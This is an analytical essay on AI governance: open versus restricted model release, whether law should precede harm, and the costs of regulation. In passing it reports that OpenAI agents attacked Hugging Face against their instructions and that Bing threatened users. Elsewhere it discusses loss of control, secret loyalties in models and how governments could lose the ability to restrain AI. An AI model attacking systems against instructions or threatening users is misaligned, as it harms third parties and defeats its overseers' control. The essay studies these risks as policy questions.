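Surveys show how much experts disagree but not always why. *Why They Disagree* (revised September 2026) uses language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast between 2018 and 2026. For existential risk, it pairs each optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and looks for the premises on which they conflict. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values.

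The speakers disagree more about the model's values for c, m and u than about how bad a catastrophe would be. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards at each step, and he expects well-behaved systems to help defeat any that go wrong. He therefore thinks c is high and u is low, which would make controllers and outsiders the main people to worry about. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks c is close to zero in the long run and that there may be no second chance after a failure. If he is right, the character of the person in charge of a superintelligence hardly matters, because that person will not stay in charge.

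The study classifies the argument that human misuse is the real danger as optimistic about existential risk, and the argument that centralised AI would let a few people subjugate everyone else as pessimistic. Both are about the people who use AI, but speakers make the first to explain why they don't fear the machines. Someone who says "the real danger is misuse" may therefore be dismissing loss of control or warning about tyrants, and anyone quoting the statement as evidence that controllers are dangerous should check which the speaker meant.

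One host chose all these guests, so the number who make an argument is weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere and no evidence of whether it is true. Two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the models' later judgements about where pairs of speakers disagreed. Still, an earlier project that spent months bringing opposing experts together also attributed their disagreement mainly to forecasts and causal models. That is mildly encouraging, since new evidence can change forecasts more easily than values.

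### Restricted access or open release?

The remedies conflict most over who should have the most capable models. Restricting access guards against misuse by outsiders but leaves control with fewer people, while publishing a model's weights spreads control but makes that misuse easier.

The strongest argument for restriction is that a very small proportion of users could do enormous harm. Suppose that one person in ten million wants to start an epidemic and could do it with a model's help. Among 100 million users there would be about ten such people. Among 1,000 users, the chance of even one would be about one in ten thousand, and vetting could lower it further. Restriction is also easier to reverse than release, because a developer cannot recall published weights. One of the pessimists in *Why They Disagree* adds that open release spreads powerful systems before anyone has had time to make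 them safe.

LeCun rejects part of this case. In his 2024 interview he argued that language models gave people trying to make biological weapons no meaningful help beyond what they could find with a search engine or in a library, and that building such weapons takes practical expertise a model cannot supply. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Anthropic now puts biology safeguards on the version of its model that anyone can buy, so it evidently does not regard the help as negligible. LeCun's point about practical expertise is still a good reason to think that fewer users could build such weapons than would like to.

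The best case for open release is that nobody should have to depend on the goodwill of a few controllers. When the American government moved against Claude Fable 5, customers around the world lost access for more than two weeks. Neither the government nor Anthropic could have switched off copies customers were running on their own computers. An opposition party or a newspaper with its own copy of a model can keep using it even if the company, or a minister with influence over the company, wants them to stop. Outside researchers can also examine published weights for a secret loyalty, although they may not find it.

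LeCun goes further, arguing that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. He expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant that is at least as capable as the systems trying to manipulate them and that would block propaganda much as a filter blocks spam. Another speaker in *Why They Disagree* argues that open source and competition keep AI capabilities close to equal, which prevents any one company from pulling far ahead.

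Open release works better against propaganda than against robots or surveillance. A newspaper that downloads a model still lacks a data centre, so a company that can run a million copies of the same model has a huge advantage over it. The developer may also have a better model that it has not published. Open release can even help some controllers. Any government can download published weights and use them to search its citizens' messages, and no supplier can refuse. The Department of Defense would have had little need to argue with Anthropic about surveillance if Claude's weights had been public.

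The better policy depends on the capability. Restriction is easier to justify where one attacker could do irreversible harm before anyone could respond, as with a new pathogen, while open release is easier to justify for skills that people need to hold the powerful to account, such as analysing public records or checking a legal argument. But a general-purpose model may have both kinds of capability. A developer could leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data before publishing the weights, but a well-funded group might be able to train the model on it afterwards.

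Delaying wider access to a new model is a partial compromise. The developer first gives the model to people who can repair the weaknesses it exposes, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and widens access once they have had time to do so. During the delay, however, the developer and its chosen partners have the kind of exclusive access that could help someone seize power, and the developer has an interest in prolonging the delay. A delay is much safer if someone outside the company can inspect how the company uses the model in the meantime and has a say in when the delay ends.

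## The argument that law must come before the harm

A right to inspect how a developer uses a restricted model is worth little if the legislature creates it only after the developer has misused the model. Supporters of early legal constraint think the same is true of most limits on controllers. Their argument has four premises:

1. The harm may be irreversible.
2. The power to legislate may shrink.
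3. Lawmakers already know enough to write useful rules.
4. Early rules cost less than the harm they avert.

The argument needs all four premises. If lawmakers could always act in time once they saw an irreversible harm coming, they could safely wait. If they might act too late but did not know what to require, an early law would probably require the wrong things.

The argument for legislating early applies to any harm that the law cannot put right afterwards, even if the harm is not permanent. Few political harms are strictly irreversible, since people have overthrown many dictatorships. Liability works fairly well for ordinary accidents because a company that injures a customer can pay damages. But a president who has seized power with robot soldiers also controls the courts that would have to order compensation, and no payment would revive the people his soldiers had killed.

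### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that society can still control a technology early in its life, but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once those effects are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people cite this dilemma much more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

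Technologies become harder to control mainly because they become entrenched. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that an innovation's benefits tend to come immediately and go to particular people, while its harms tend to come later and be spread across everyone. By the time anyone can prove the harm, companies and customers have built their plans around the technology and will fight to keep it.

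People who want early law emphasise the second half of the dilemma, and their opponents the first. Collingridge wanted society to prefer decisions it could correct quickly and cheaply, and to keep alternatives available. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, because mistakes with them take a long time to fix. A frontier data centre has all four features. But by the same reasoning, he would also have wanted early laws to be easy to correct.

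*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) argues that AI is already so widespread that strict regulation would shut down more of its good uses, such as scientific research, than its wasteful or malicious ones. That is plausible for chatbots, but some uses of AI are not yet widespread. A rule about who may command robot soldiers would still be early, and it would not restrict access to chatbots.

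### When the controller can influence the lawmaker

Advanced AI, unlike a car, could do political work for whoever controls it. A company could use its models to work out which message would sway each legislator and each group of voters. Like the imagined medicine company, it could also become too important for ministers to challenge. A government that controls an AI system doesn't need to influence lawmakers if its party has the majority. Some controllers might instead escape the law by using a system in secret or moving the work to a country with weaker rules.

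Misuse of AI by those who control it worsens Collingridge's dilemma, the problem that a technology's harms often become clear only after it has become hard to control. People can usually prove that a factory is polluting a river while their legislature still has the power to stop it. But if a leader uses AI to disable his opponents, they may no longer be able to pass a law by the time there is proof that one was needed.

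Experience with other risks gives some reason to doubt that the power to legislate will shrink. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that people who campaign for environmental and safety rules often lose at first, then win as the activity grows, the damage becomes harder to deny and engineers find cheaper remedies. Something similar may be happening with AI, since state prosecutors were investigating OpenAI within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. But the article counts late regulation as a success only if the law can catch up before nature suffers a sudden collapse or irreversible damage. A legislature that has lost its independence may not recover the way a river often does once a factory stops polluting it.

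### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to identify what would prevent governments from restraining AI if they later decided to. He starts from a plan in which governments ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would undermine the ban, and verify one another's compliance. He then lists 15 ways this plan could become much harder or impossible, and grades each by how easily governments could reverse it.

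| Grade | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued progress in algorithms; new methods that need less training; development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of models that can survive without human help |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small clusters; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
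| Reversible | Ways around chip monitoring; AI company influence; states' refusal to accept international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Much of the list follows from training being far easier to restrict than use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but a few are enough to run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. A government has no reliable way to prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

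Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, and that the factor is k. After n years, training it in the same time will take

10,000 ÷ k<sup>n</sup>

chips. The number falls to ten after about 6.3 years if k is 3, and after about 1.7 years if k is 60. A law that monitored only large clusters would no longer cover that model, and lawmakers cannot tell from these estimates whether they have two years or six.

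Barnett thinks governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, and concludes that they should act early. That is a reason for caution, but the point could be decades away. The grades are his own untested judgements. He is mainly concerned with catastrophically dangerous systems, and he treats governments as the ones restraining them. None of the 15 pathways describes a government that fails to restrain AI because it is using AI to stay in power.

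Some of his remedies might even help such a government. He suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large cloud companies, because inspectors can monitor a few big data centres more easily than thousands of small ones. Concentrating computing power this way would also make it easier for a president to cut off his opponents' access to AI.

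### Is company influence temporary?

Barnett expects AI companies to become richer and more powerful, to lobby against restraint, and perhaps to use their own systems to win over the public. He mentions that one AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. He still rates company influence as reversible.

The most obvious way for a company to block a law is to influence politicians. If voters can replace those politicians at the next election, a legislature that fails to act this year can act in three years, which weakens the premise that the power to legislate may shrink. Governments have also broken up very powerful companies before.

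But a temporary loss of power can have permanent effects. According to Barnett's table of how the pathways interact, company influence makes states' refusal of international verification more damaging, and that refusal may directly lead to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. Company influence and society's dependence on AI also make each other worse, and he rates dependence as difficult to reverse. A legislature might recover completely after four years under the industry's influence, but that would be too late if a company had trained a catastrophically dangerous model in the second year.

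Reversing a company's influence also takes elections, courts and a free press, which someone attempting a coup would attack. Barnett's grade is therefore reasonable for a company that lobbies, but far too optimistic for a president with a loyal robot army. The case for acting before the harm is stronger for limits on who may command such an army than for most business regulations.

Those are also the limits a president has most reason to remove. Collingridge advised making decisions easy to correct, but a law that is easy to correct is also easy for a president with a majority to repeal. A legislature could partly solve this problem by letting a regulator adjust the technical details while making the central prohibition hard to repeal.

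### What waiting costs

Suppose that misuse of an AI system would do 1,000 units of harm and has a 0.1 chance of happening. With no law, the expected harm is 100 units. A fully effective law passed now imposes a burden of 20 units, whether or not the danger turns out to be real.

The legislature could wait instead. If there is no danger, it spends nothing. If there is, events reveal it, and the legislature attempts to stop it with a law that also costs 20. The attempt succeeds with probability q, and if it fails, the full harm occurs. The expected cost of waiting is then

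0.1 × [q × 20 + (1 − q) × 1,000].

If q is 0.5, the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × (10 + 500) = 51, much more than the loss from the early law. If q is 0.9, the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × (18 + 100) = 11.8, and the early law is not worth passing. The two losses are equal when q is about 0.82.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Early law that prevents all the harm | 20 |
| Early law that prevents half the harm | 70 |
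| Waiting, with q = 0.5 | 51 |
| Waiting, with q = 0.9 | 11.8 |
| Spending 5 now to raise q from 0.5 to 0.9, then waiting | 16.8 |

An early law that prevents only half the harm results in a total loss of 20 + 50 = 70, so waiting is better even with q at 0.5. To beat waiting, the early law has to prevent at least 69% of the harm. Unless q is already high, the policy with the lowest total loss is to spend 5 on measures that make a later law more likely to work, such as training inspectors or requiring companies to report what their models can do.

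These numbers are invented. The example assumes that the law passed after waiting imposes a burden only if it works, that people can measure harm and the burden of a law in the same unit, and that they care only about averages. Someone who would accept a worse average outcome to avoid the worst one should favour early law more than the table suggests.

The example also assumes that a legislature that passes a weak law now cannot strengthen it later. If it can, and the second attempt also costs 20 and works half the time, the weak early law costs

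20 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 500) = 46,

which is slightly better than waiting. But a weak law might also make people complacent, so that the second attempt was less likely to succeed.

The assumption that waiting always reveals the danger is doubtful for misuse by controllers, who have strong reasons to hide it. One could account for this in q by dividing the success of a late law into three steps: someone discovers the danger, the legislature passes a law in time, and the controller obeys it. If each step has an 80% chance of success, q is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. For q to reach the break-even point, each step would need a chance of about 93%, which slow legislatures make harder to achieve. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes the pacing problem, the inability of legal institutions to keep up with new technology, as structural.

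The legislature's performance today would also be too generous an estimate of q, which is its chance of success if the danger is real. In that case, the legislature would probably face a powerful controller who wants to stop it. But the same controller might defy an early law, so it is also too generous to assume that an early law works perfectly.

Nobody knows the probability of harm. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the probability of loss of control indeterminate and concludes that governments cannot rely on probability estimates alone. But the choice in the example doesn't require an exact figure. If q starts at 0.5, the preparatory measure is the best policy for any probability of harm between about 1.3% and 12.7%. Below that range, waiting is best, and above it, the fully effective early law is best.

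### An option has to be usable

Real options theory, from economics, deals with when to wait before investing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies it to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. If an investment is irreversible and its value uncertain, the chance to wait and learn more is valuable, so a company should not invest merely because it looks profitable. Opponents of early law could make the same argument for delaying legislation.

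According to a 1974 result by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, summarised in *Metis AI* (2026), there is value in keeping the ability to act differently as new information arrives. This can support either passing a law early or waiting, depending on which step is irreversible. A legislature can't undo a successful coup, but it can repeal a bad law, although companies and officials often grow attached to such laws. If the harm is harder to reverse than the law, the theory favours an early law that prevents the harm.

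*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also notes that waiting counts as an option only if whoever waits has a credible right to act later and limited losses in the meantime. A legislature that might lose its power has no credible right to act later. On the same theory, a small pilot project is worth funding only if it improves what a company can do when it decides. The preparatory measure in the example is worth 5 for the same reason.

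In *Radical Optionality*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) oppose strict rules for now but want governments to acquire the expertise, information and legal powers to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing take years, so they think a government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late. They expect taxpayers to pay most of the cost and the burden on AI companies to be negligible.

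They go too far in arguing that even a 5% chance of helping would justify almost unlimited government spending on this. In the example, preparation is worse than the early law if it costs more than 8.2, and worse than waiting if it costs more than 39.2. A programme with a small chance of helping may also have a small chance of doing harm. For instance, if the new experts and powers all belong to the executive, preparation makes it easier to restrain a company but harder to restrain a president. Courts and legislatures need some of the expertise and information too.

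### Do lawmakers know enough?

Since an early law in the example has to prevent 69% of the harm, lawmakers need a fairly good idea of what to forbid. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology doesn't always bring unfamiliar dangers. Regulators can predict much of what the fumes from a new kind of engine will do, because the chemistry is familiar. The article finds regulation hardest when the cause of harm is new, when the effects depend heavily on how people respond, or when the technology is poorly defined, and it puts AI in the last group.

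Misuse of AI by those who control it combines a new technology with an old danger. A legislature can forbid one person from commanding an army of robots, or require an agency to get a court's approval before it searches everyone's messages, without understanding how a model works. It knows much less about how to find a secret loyalty in a model, or how capable a model must be before it is dangerous. An early law about who may give which orders is therefore more likely to work than one about the technical properties of models.

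Even laws about conduct can be badly drafted. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites an American computer-crime law from 1984 under which, read literally, people could be jailed for sharing a password with their spouse. More time for drafting may not satisfy critics either. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, one expert noted that many people still thought the European Union's AI Act was rushed and too early, even though it had taken years to draft. Another called its definitions too broad and ambiguous, while others thought the breadth would help keep the law useful as AI changes.

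### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) that AI doesn't need special preparation. He was writing mainly about research and planning, but most of his argument also applies to law. He expects AI to develop much as energy and transport did, with many competing suppliers, gradual improvement, and people solving most problems as they appear.

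Hanson argues that competition already limits the harm people do to one another. Armies restrain each other, and an employee whose boss mistreats him can find another job. He sees no reason this should stop working when AI takes over some of the roles, since people will have AI advisers of their own. Companies and armies already run the risk that managers or officers will stop obeying the people they answer to, and he thinks the usual safeguards against such coups are mostly good enough. The owner of an AI system that might injure bystanders can buy liability insurance.

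Hanson adds that controlling a system has usually depended on knowing in detail how it works, and that money invested now will pay for more analysis later. At a return of 5% a year, for example, a research budget doubles in about 14 years. He thinks early work on control would make sense if AI advanced in unusually large jumps, or "lumps", so that a single breakthrough could put one system far ahead of all the others, but that the history of innovation makes this unlikely.

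The argument is persuasive for an AI system that schedules taxis, one of Hanson's examples, because the company would quickly notice if the cars stopped arriving and could replace the system. It is less persuasive when the people who control an AI misuse it. Hanson writes that he is not especially threatened if someone else loses control of their own company, but everyone in a country is threatened if its president turns the army against them. Liability insurance would not help, because victims need a court that can make the insurer pay. They also cannot switch to another government without leaving the country.

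Hanson's point about money also leaves out problems that later spending cannot fix. A larger research budget in 2040 would not restore a legislature's independence or shorten the years it takes to build a competent regulator. The case for acting early also does not depend entirely on sudden jumps. Algorithms can improve gradually until a law requiring the monitoring of large computing clusters no longer covers dangerous models, and a society can come to depend on a company a little more each year.

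A year after Hanson's post, 24 researchers, including Bengio and Hinton, made an early version of the opposite case in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). They argued that governments should prepare for the largest risks well before they materialise. They wrote that the world had taken decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that "for AI, decades could be too long". They feared an irreversible loss of control, but also warned that AI in the hands of a few powerful actors could make mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance easier.

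The paper by Bengio and colleagues is a short statement of expert opinion and does not prove that the danger is close. Its proposals are more modest than its warnings might suggest. They wanted regulators to protect whistleblowers and to require companies to register frontier systems and report incidents. They also wanted governments to immediately build the capacity to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable future systems. This is closer to the preparatory measure in the example than to a full early law. Hanson would probably still object that nobody knows yet what to prepare for.

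That objection is weaker than it was in 2022, when Hanson wrote that no machine-learning system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". None has attempted one since, but OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face against their instructions. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense has also shown how little force a supplier's terms may have when the government objects to them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson said that people should usually wait until problems "show themselves in a substantial form", though he allowed that there could be exceptions. By that test, lawmakers now have enough experience to draft rules on testing safeguards and military contracts. They have no experience of robot armies or secret loyalties, and a legislature that waited for it in those cases might lose the power to act.

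## The argument that early law does damage

Nobody knows the probabilities that would settle whether a legislature should act early or wait, so the decision depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. When the evidence is unclear, an AI system will be restricted if the people who want to build or use it must show that it is safe, but not if the people who want a restriction must show that it is needed.

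### Who has to prove what

The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law, has a weak form and a strong one. Under the weak form, which governments accepted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to this, since legislators who waited for certainty would hardly ever pass a law, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Under the strong form, nobody may start a risky activity until they have shown that it is safe.

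The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids regulation too, because regulation also has risks. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and the smoke kills people, so a consistent regulator would have to forbid both the reactors, which might melt down, and the ban. Sunstein thinks the strong form seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Similarly, a ban on training large AI models might prevent a coup, but it might also delay a cancer drug or give dangerous powers to the officials who enforce it.

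Sunstein kept a narrower version of the precautionary principle for catastrophic harm, which he defended in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When regulators cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe, he thinks it can make sense to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. They must still consider what the precaution costs and whether it could itself cause a catastrophe. A dictatorship that nobody can remove is a good candidate for this rule. But if the worst result of leaving AI companies alone is that a chief executive seizes the country, and the worst result of government control is that a president does, regulators cannot use maximin to choose between the two policies.

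Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, puts the burden of proof on the regulator. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. In Winter and Bullock's summary of his position on AI, government would only enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself, for instance through voluntary standards.

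Thierer's default works well for a product whose faults soon become obvious to customers who can stop buying it. It works less well for robot soldiers that would carry out a president's illegal orders, though his exception for serious harm probably covers them. Thierer wants to protect inventors from the state, so his argument doesn't justify letting an agency experiment on citizens by searching their messages.

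### Rules written in ignorance

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that early rules often aim at the wrong thing. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which may transform society but will take decades to do so. They warn that regulation can fix categories before anyone knows which ones matter. For example, a law that classifies hiring as "high-risk" may cover both a program that rejects applicants and one that only turns scanned forms into text. They still support regulation, but say this is a reason to make it flexible.

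In May 2026, Colorado replaced an early AI law, its 2024 AI Act, with one based mainly on giving people notice. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the original, but no court had ruled on the challenges. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The change shows that a legislature can undo an early law, but it doesn't show whether Colorado was correcting a mistake or giving in to pressure.

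Some researchers think lawmakers should gather more evidence first. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. That standard seems reasonable for a ban on a whole class of models, because such a ban would be expensive if the danger turned out not to be real.

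Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass some laws sooner. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring manufacturers to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it makes the label more useful. They list 15 goals for regulation that would produce evidence about AI, such as registering frontier models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the United States had fully achieved only one, a government institute to study AI.

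Their best argument is that companies produce much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also advise companies against writing down dangers that might later come up in court. A legislature that waits for evidence under these conditions may wait a long time. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco companies used the demand for more proof to delay regulation, and that five of the evidence-based proposal's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. These two points are reasons to read the proposal carefully, but they do not refute it.

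The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry and incident reporting, though they did not say what regulators should do about either. But Casper and colleagues wrote their list mainly with developers in mind. Under it, a government would learn a great deal about companies, while the public would learn very little about how the government uses its own systems.

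The objection from ignorance is therefore a good argument against detailed technical rules and broad lists of forbidden products, but a weak one against duties to disclose or rules about who may give which orders.

### Medicines that arrive late

The most attractive account of what delay could cost comes from Amodei. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI led to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, and a law delayed the treatments by six months, the delay would cost

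10,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 500,000 lives.

Regulators may give too little weight to deaths caused by delaying a good drug, because those patients die without knowing that it could have saved them, while patients injured by a bad drug can complain on television. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes some harmful rules to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than harm from failing to act.

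But some laws would not delay medicines at all, such as one requiring an agency to get a court's approval before it searches everyone's messages. Even a law that held up the newest models might delay a treatment by less time, because drug developers also need laboratory work, clinical trials and factories. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that bottlenecks between better AI and its effects will spread those effects over decades. If he is right, delaying a model by a month would do less harm than calculated.

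Amodei evidently doesn't think the benefits rule out all delay. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), he has proposed a legal "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI. The potential loss of medicines is a powerful reason not to halt all advanced AI for years, but a poor reason to reject limits on surveillance or military command.

### A $600 billion saving?

One estimate of what regulation costs comes from *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Wagener estimated that the US government would save about $600 billion through 2035 if a federal law displaced, or preempted, state laws on AI. CCIA is a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

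About $39 billion of the total would come from cheaper contractors. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. He takes from CCIA's own research a figure of 15% for how much more productive AI makes the workers who use it, and supposes that preemption would increase the use of AI by 20%. The saving is then

$1.3 trillion × 0.15 × 0.20 = $39 billion.

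The other $561 billion would be extra tax revenue. Wagener bases this figure on a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise America's gross domestic product (GDP) by 1.5% by 2035. He assumes that the federal government will collect 17.3% of the additional GDP each year.

The Penn Wharton figure, which Knowledge at Wharton also reports, is an estimate of everything AI will add to the economy. Wagener credits all of it to preemption, as if AI would add nothing to GDP while state laws remained in force. This contradicts his assumption that preemption would increase contractors' use of AI by only 20%. If use rose by 20% across the whole economy and the gains rose in proportion, preemption would account for 20 ÷ 120, or one sixth, of the extra tax. The tax gain from preemption would then be about $94 billion, and the total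 about $133 billion.

Even the 20% is an assumption. In another estimate for CCIA, Wagener put the savings over a decade at up to $269 billion, less than half as much, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on the inputs. He also doesn't count any harm that state laws prevent. Most importantly, he objects to the cost of complying with 50 different sets of rules, which a single federal law would avoid whether it was passed before or after any harm occurred.

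### Costs that only giants can afford

Businesses often complain that regulation hurts small companies most. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, makes this argument about differing state laws on AI. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year whatever a company's size, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, but half for a start-up that earns $40 million. The start-up might then close or sell itself to the larger company, and a law meant to prevent dangerous concentrations of power would have helped create one.

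European privacy law provides some evidence that early law does damage. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, websites quickly cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%, and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. But the effect faded within the year, and the suppliers were not building frontier models.

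The large AI companies do not seem to expect to profit from every rule. In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from 781 state AI bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*. But a large company could oppose dozens of different state laws and still welcome one national licence that kept out competitors.

Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but a new challenger may outgrow the exemption and need a licence just as it begins to threaten the leading developers. Reporting incidents is a lighter burden, and a developer that can afford the chips for a frontier model can usually afford to do it. The objection is therefore a good argument against slow and expensive licences, but a weak one against simple duties that apply only to the largest models.

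### Rivals abroad

If one country restrains its developers and another does not, the less scrupulous country may end up ahead. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) argues against state laws on similar grounds, saying that a growing number of different rules threatens national security. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a stronger version of the argument. It rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with earlier technologies but argues that their policies may still be right, because the more abnormal AI is, the more dangerous it would be to slow defensive work while adversaries speed up their attacks.

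Short delays can add up. Suppose a country leads by 26 weeks and a law delays its developers by two weeks with every new generation of models. With four generations a year, they lose eight weeks a year, and the lead lasts a little over three years unless the rival slows down too. The lead may not be large to begin with. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* observes that Chinese models have consistently been only a few months behind American ones.

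The short lead also weakens the case for giving up safeguards to protect it. If rivals will have similar models within months anyway, the country gets only a brief advantage, while those who control AI are permanently less restricted. Many limits on controllers would not slow development at all. For example, requiring an American court to approve the surveillance of Americans gives China no advantage.

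Foreign competition is a stronger objection to rules for the army. Requiring several officers to approve an order to robot soldiers could slow the response in a battle, and an enemy might exploit the delay. A legislature could require several approvals for any use of the robots at home and fewer for use against a foreign attack. The objection is therefore serious for a unilateral halt to development and for some military rules, but it gives little reason to reject domestic checks on power.

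### The state as the most dangerous controller

Governments are supposed to enforce limits on AI companies, but they control AI systems themselves, along with soldiers, police and prisons. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments killed nearly 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. Other scholars dispute the total, but the history is a good reason to worry about a law that takes power from companies and gives it to officials.

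In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explain how the state's power might grow. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI might be abnormal enough to justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for it, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

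They argue that a government would have to license models and restrict the publication of weights to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. As models became cheaper to build, it would need to watch more people more closely, and the next powerful digital technology would give it a reason to keep its new powers. They cite the American government's attempts to control encryption. The government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that such software include a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions, but this took years.

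Licensing also gives officials influence over companies. Suppose that in February 2026 Anthropic had needed the executive's permission to release each new model. An official could have hinted that the next licence depended on removing the company's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth would not have had to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If the licence was then delayed, the company would have struggled to prove the real reason in court, because a regulator can usually find a technical one. If only three companies had licences, a president who wanted obedient AI would have only those three to pressure.

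An early law may also restrain companies while leaving the state free. Legislatures often exempt armed forces and intelligence agencies from technology rules, as the European Union did in its AI Act. A company might then need permission to sell a system that a security service could use in secret.

But the government can intervene even without a new law. The Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 under its existing power over exports, and the Department of Defense acted against Anthropic under existing procurement statutes. Officials could act quickly because these laws gave them broad discretion. The statute that Anthropic wanted after the suspension would have given them less discretion.

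Many laws also restrain the state. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Persuasion that the government cannot wiretap his phone without a warrant, except in extraordinary circumstances. The warrant requirement is an early legal constraint because it applies before any official listens to a call. A legislature could similarly forbid a president from unilaterally commanding robot soldiers, or let courts inspect the instructions an agency gives its AI systems. Neither rule would give the executive new power over companies.

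Whether a law reduces the total danger depends on how it changes the risk from each controller. Suppose that over ten years there is a 4% chance that a company's leaders use AI to seize power and a 3% chance that a president does, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (0.96 × 0.97) ≈ 6.9%.

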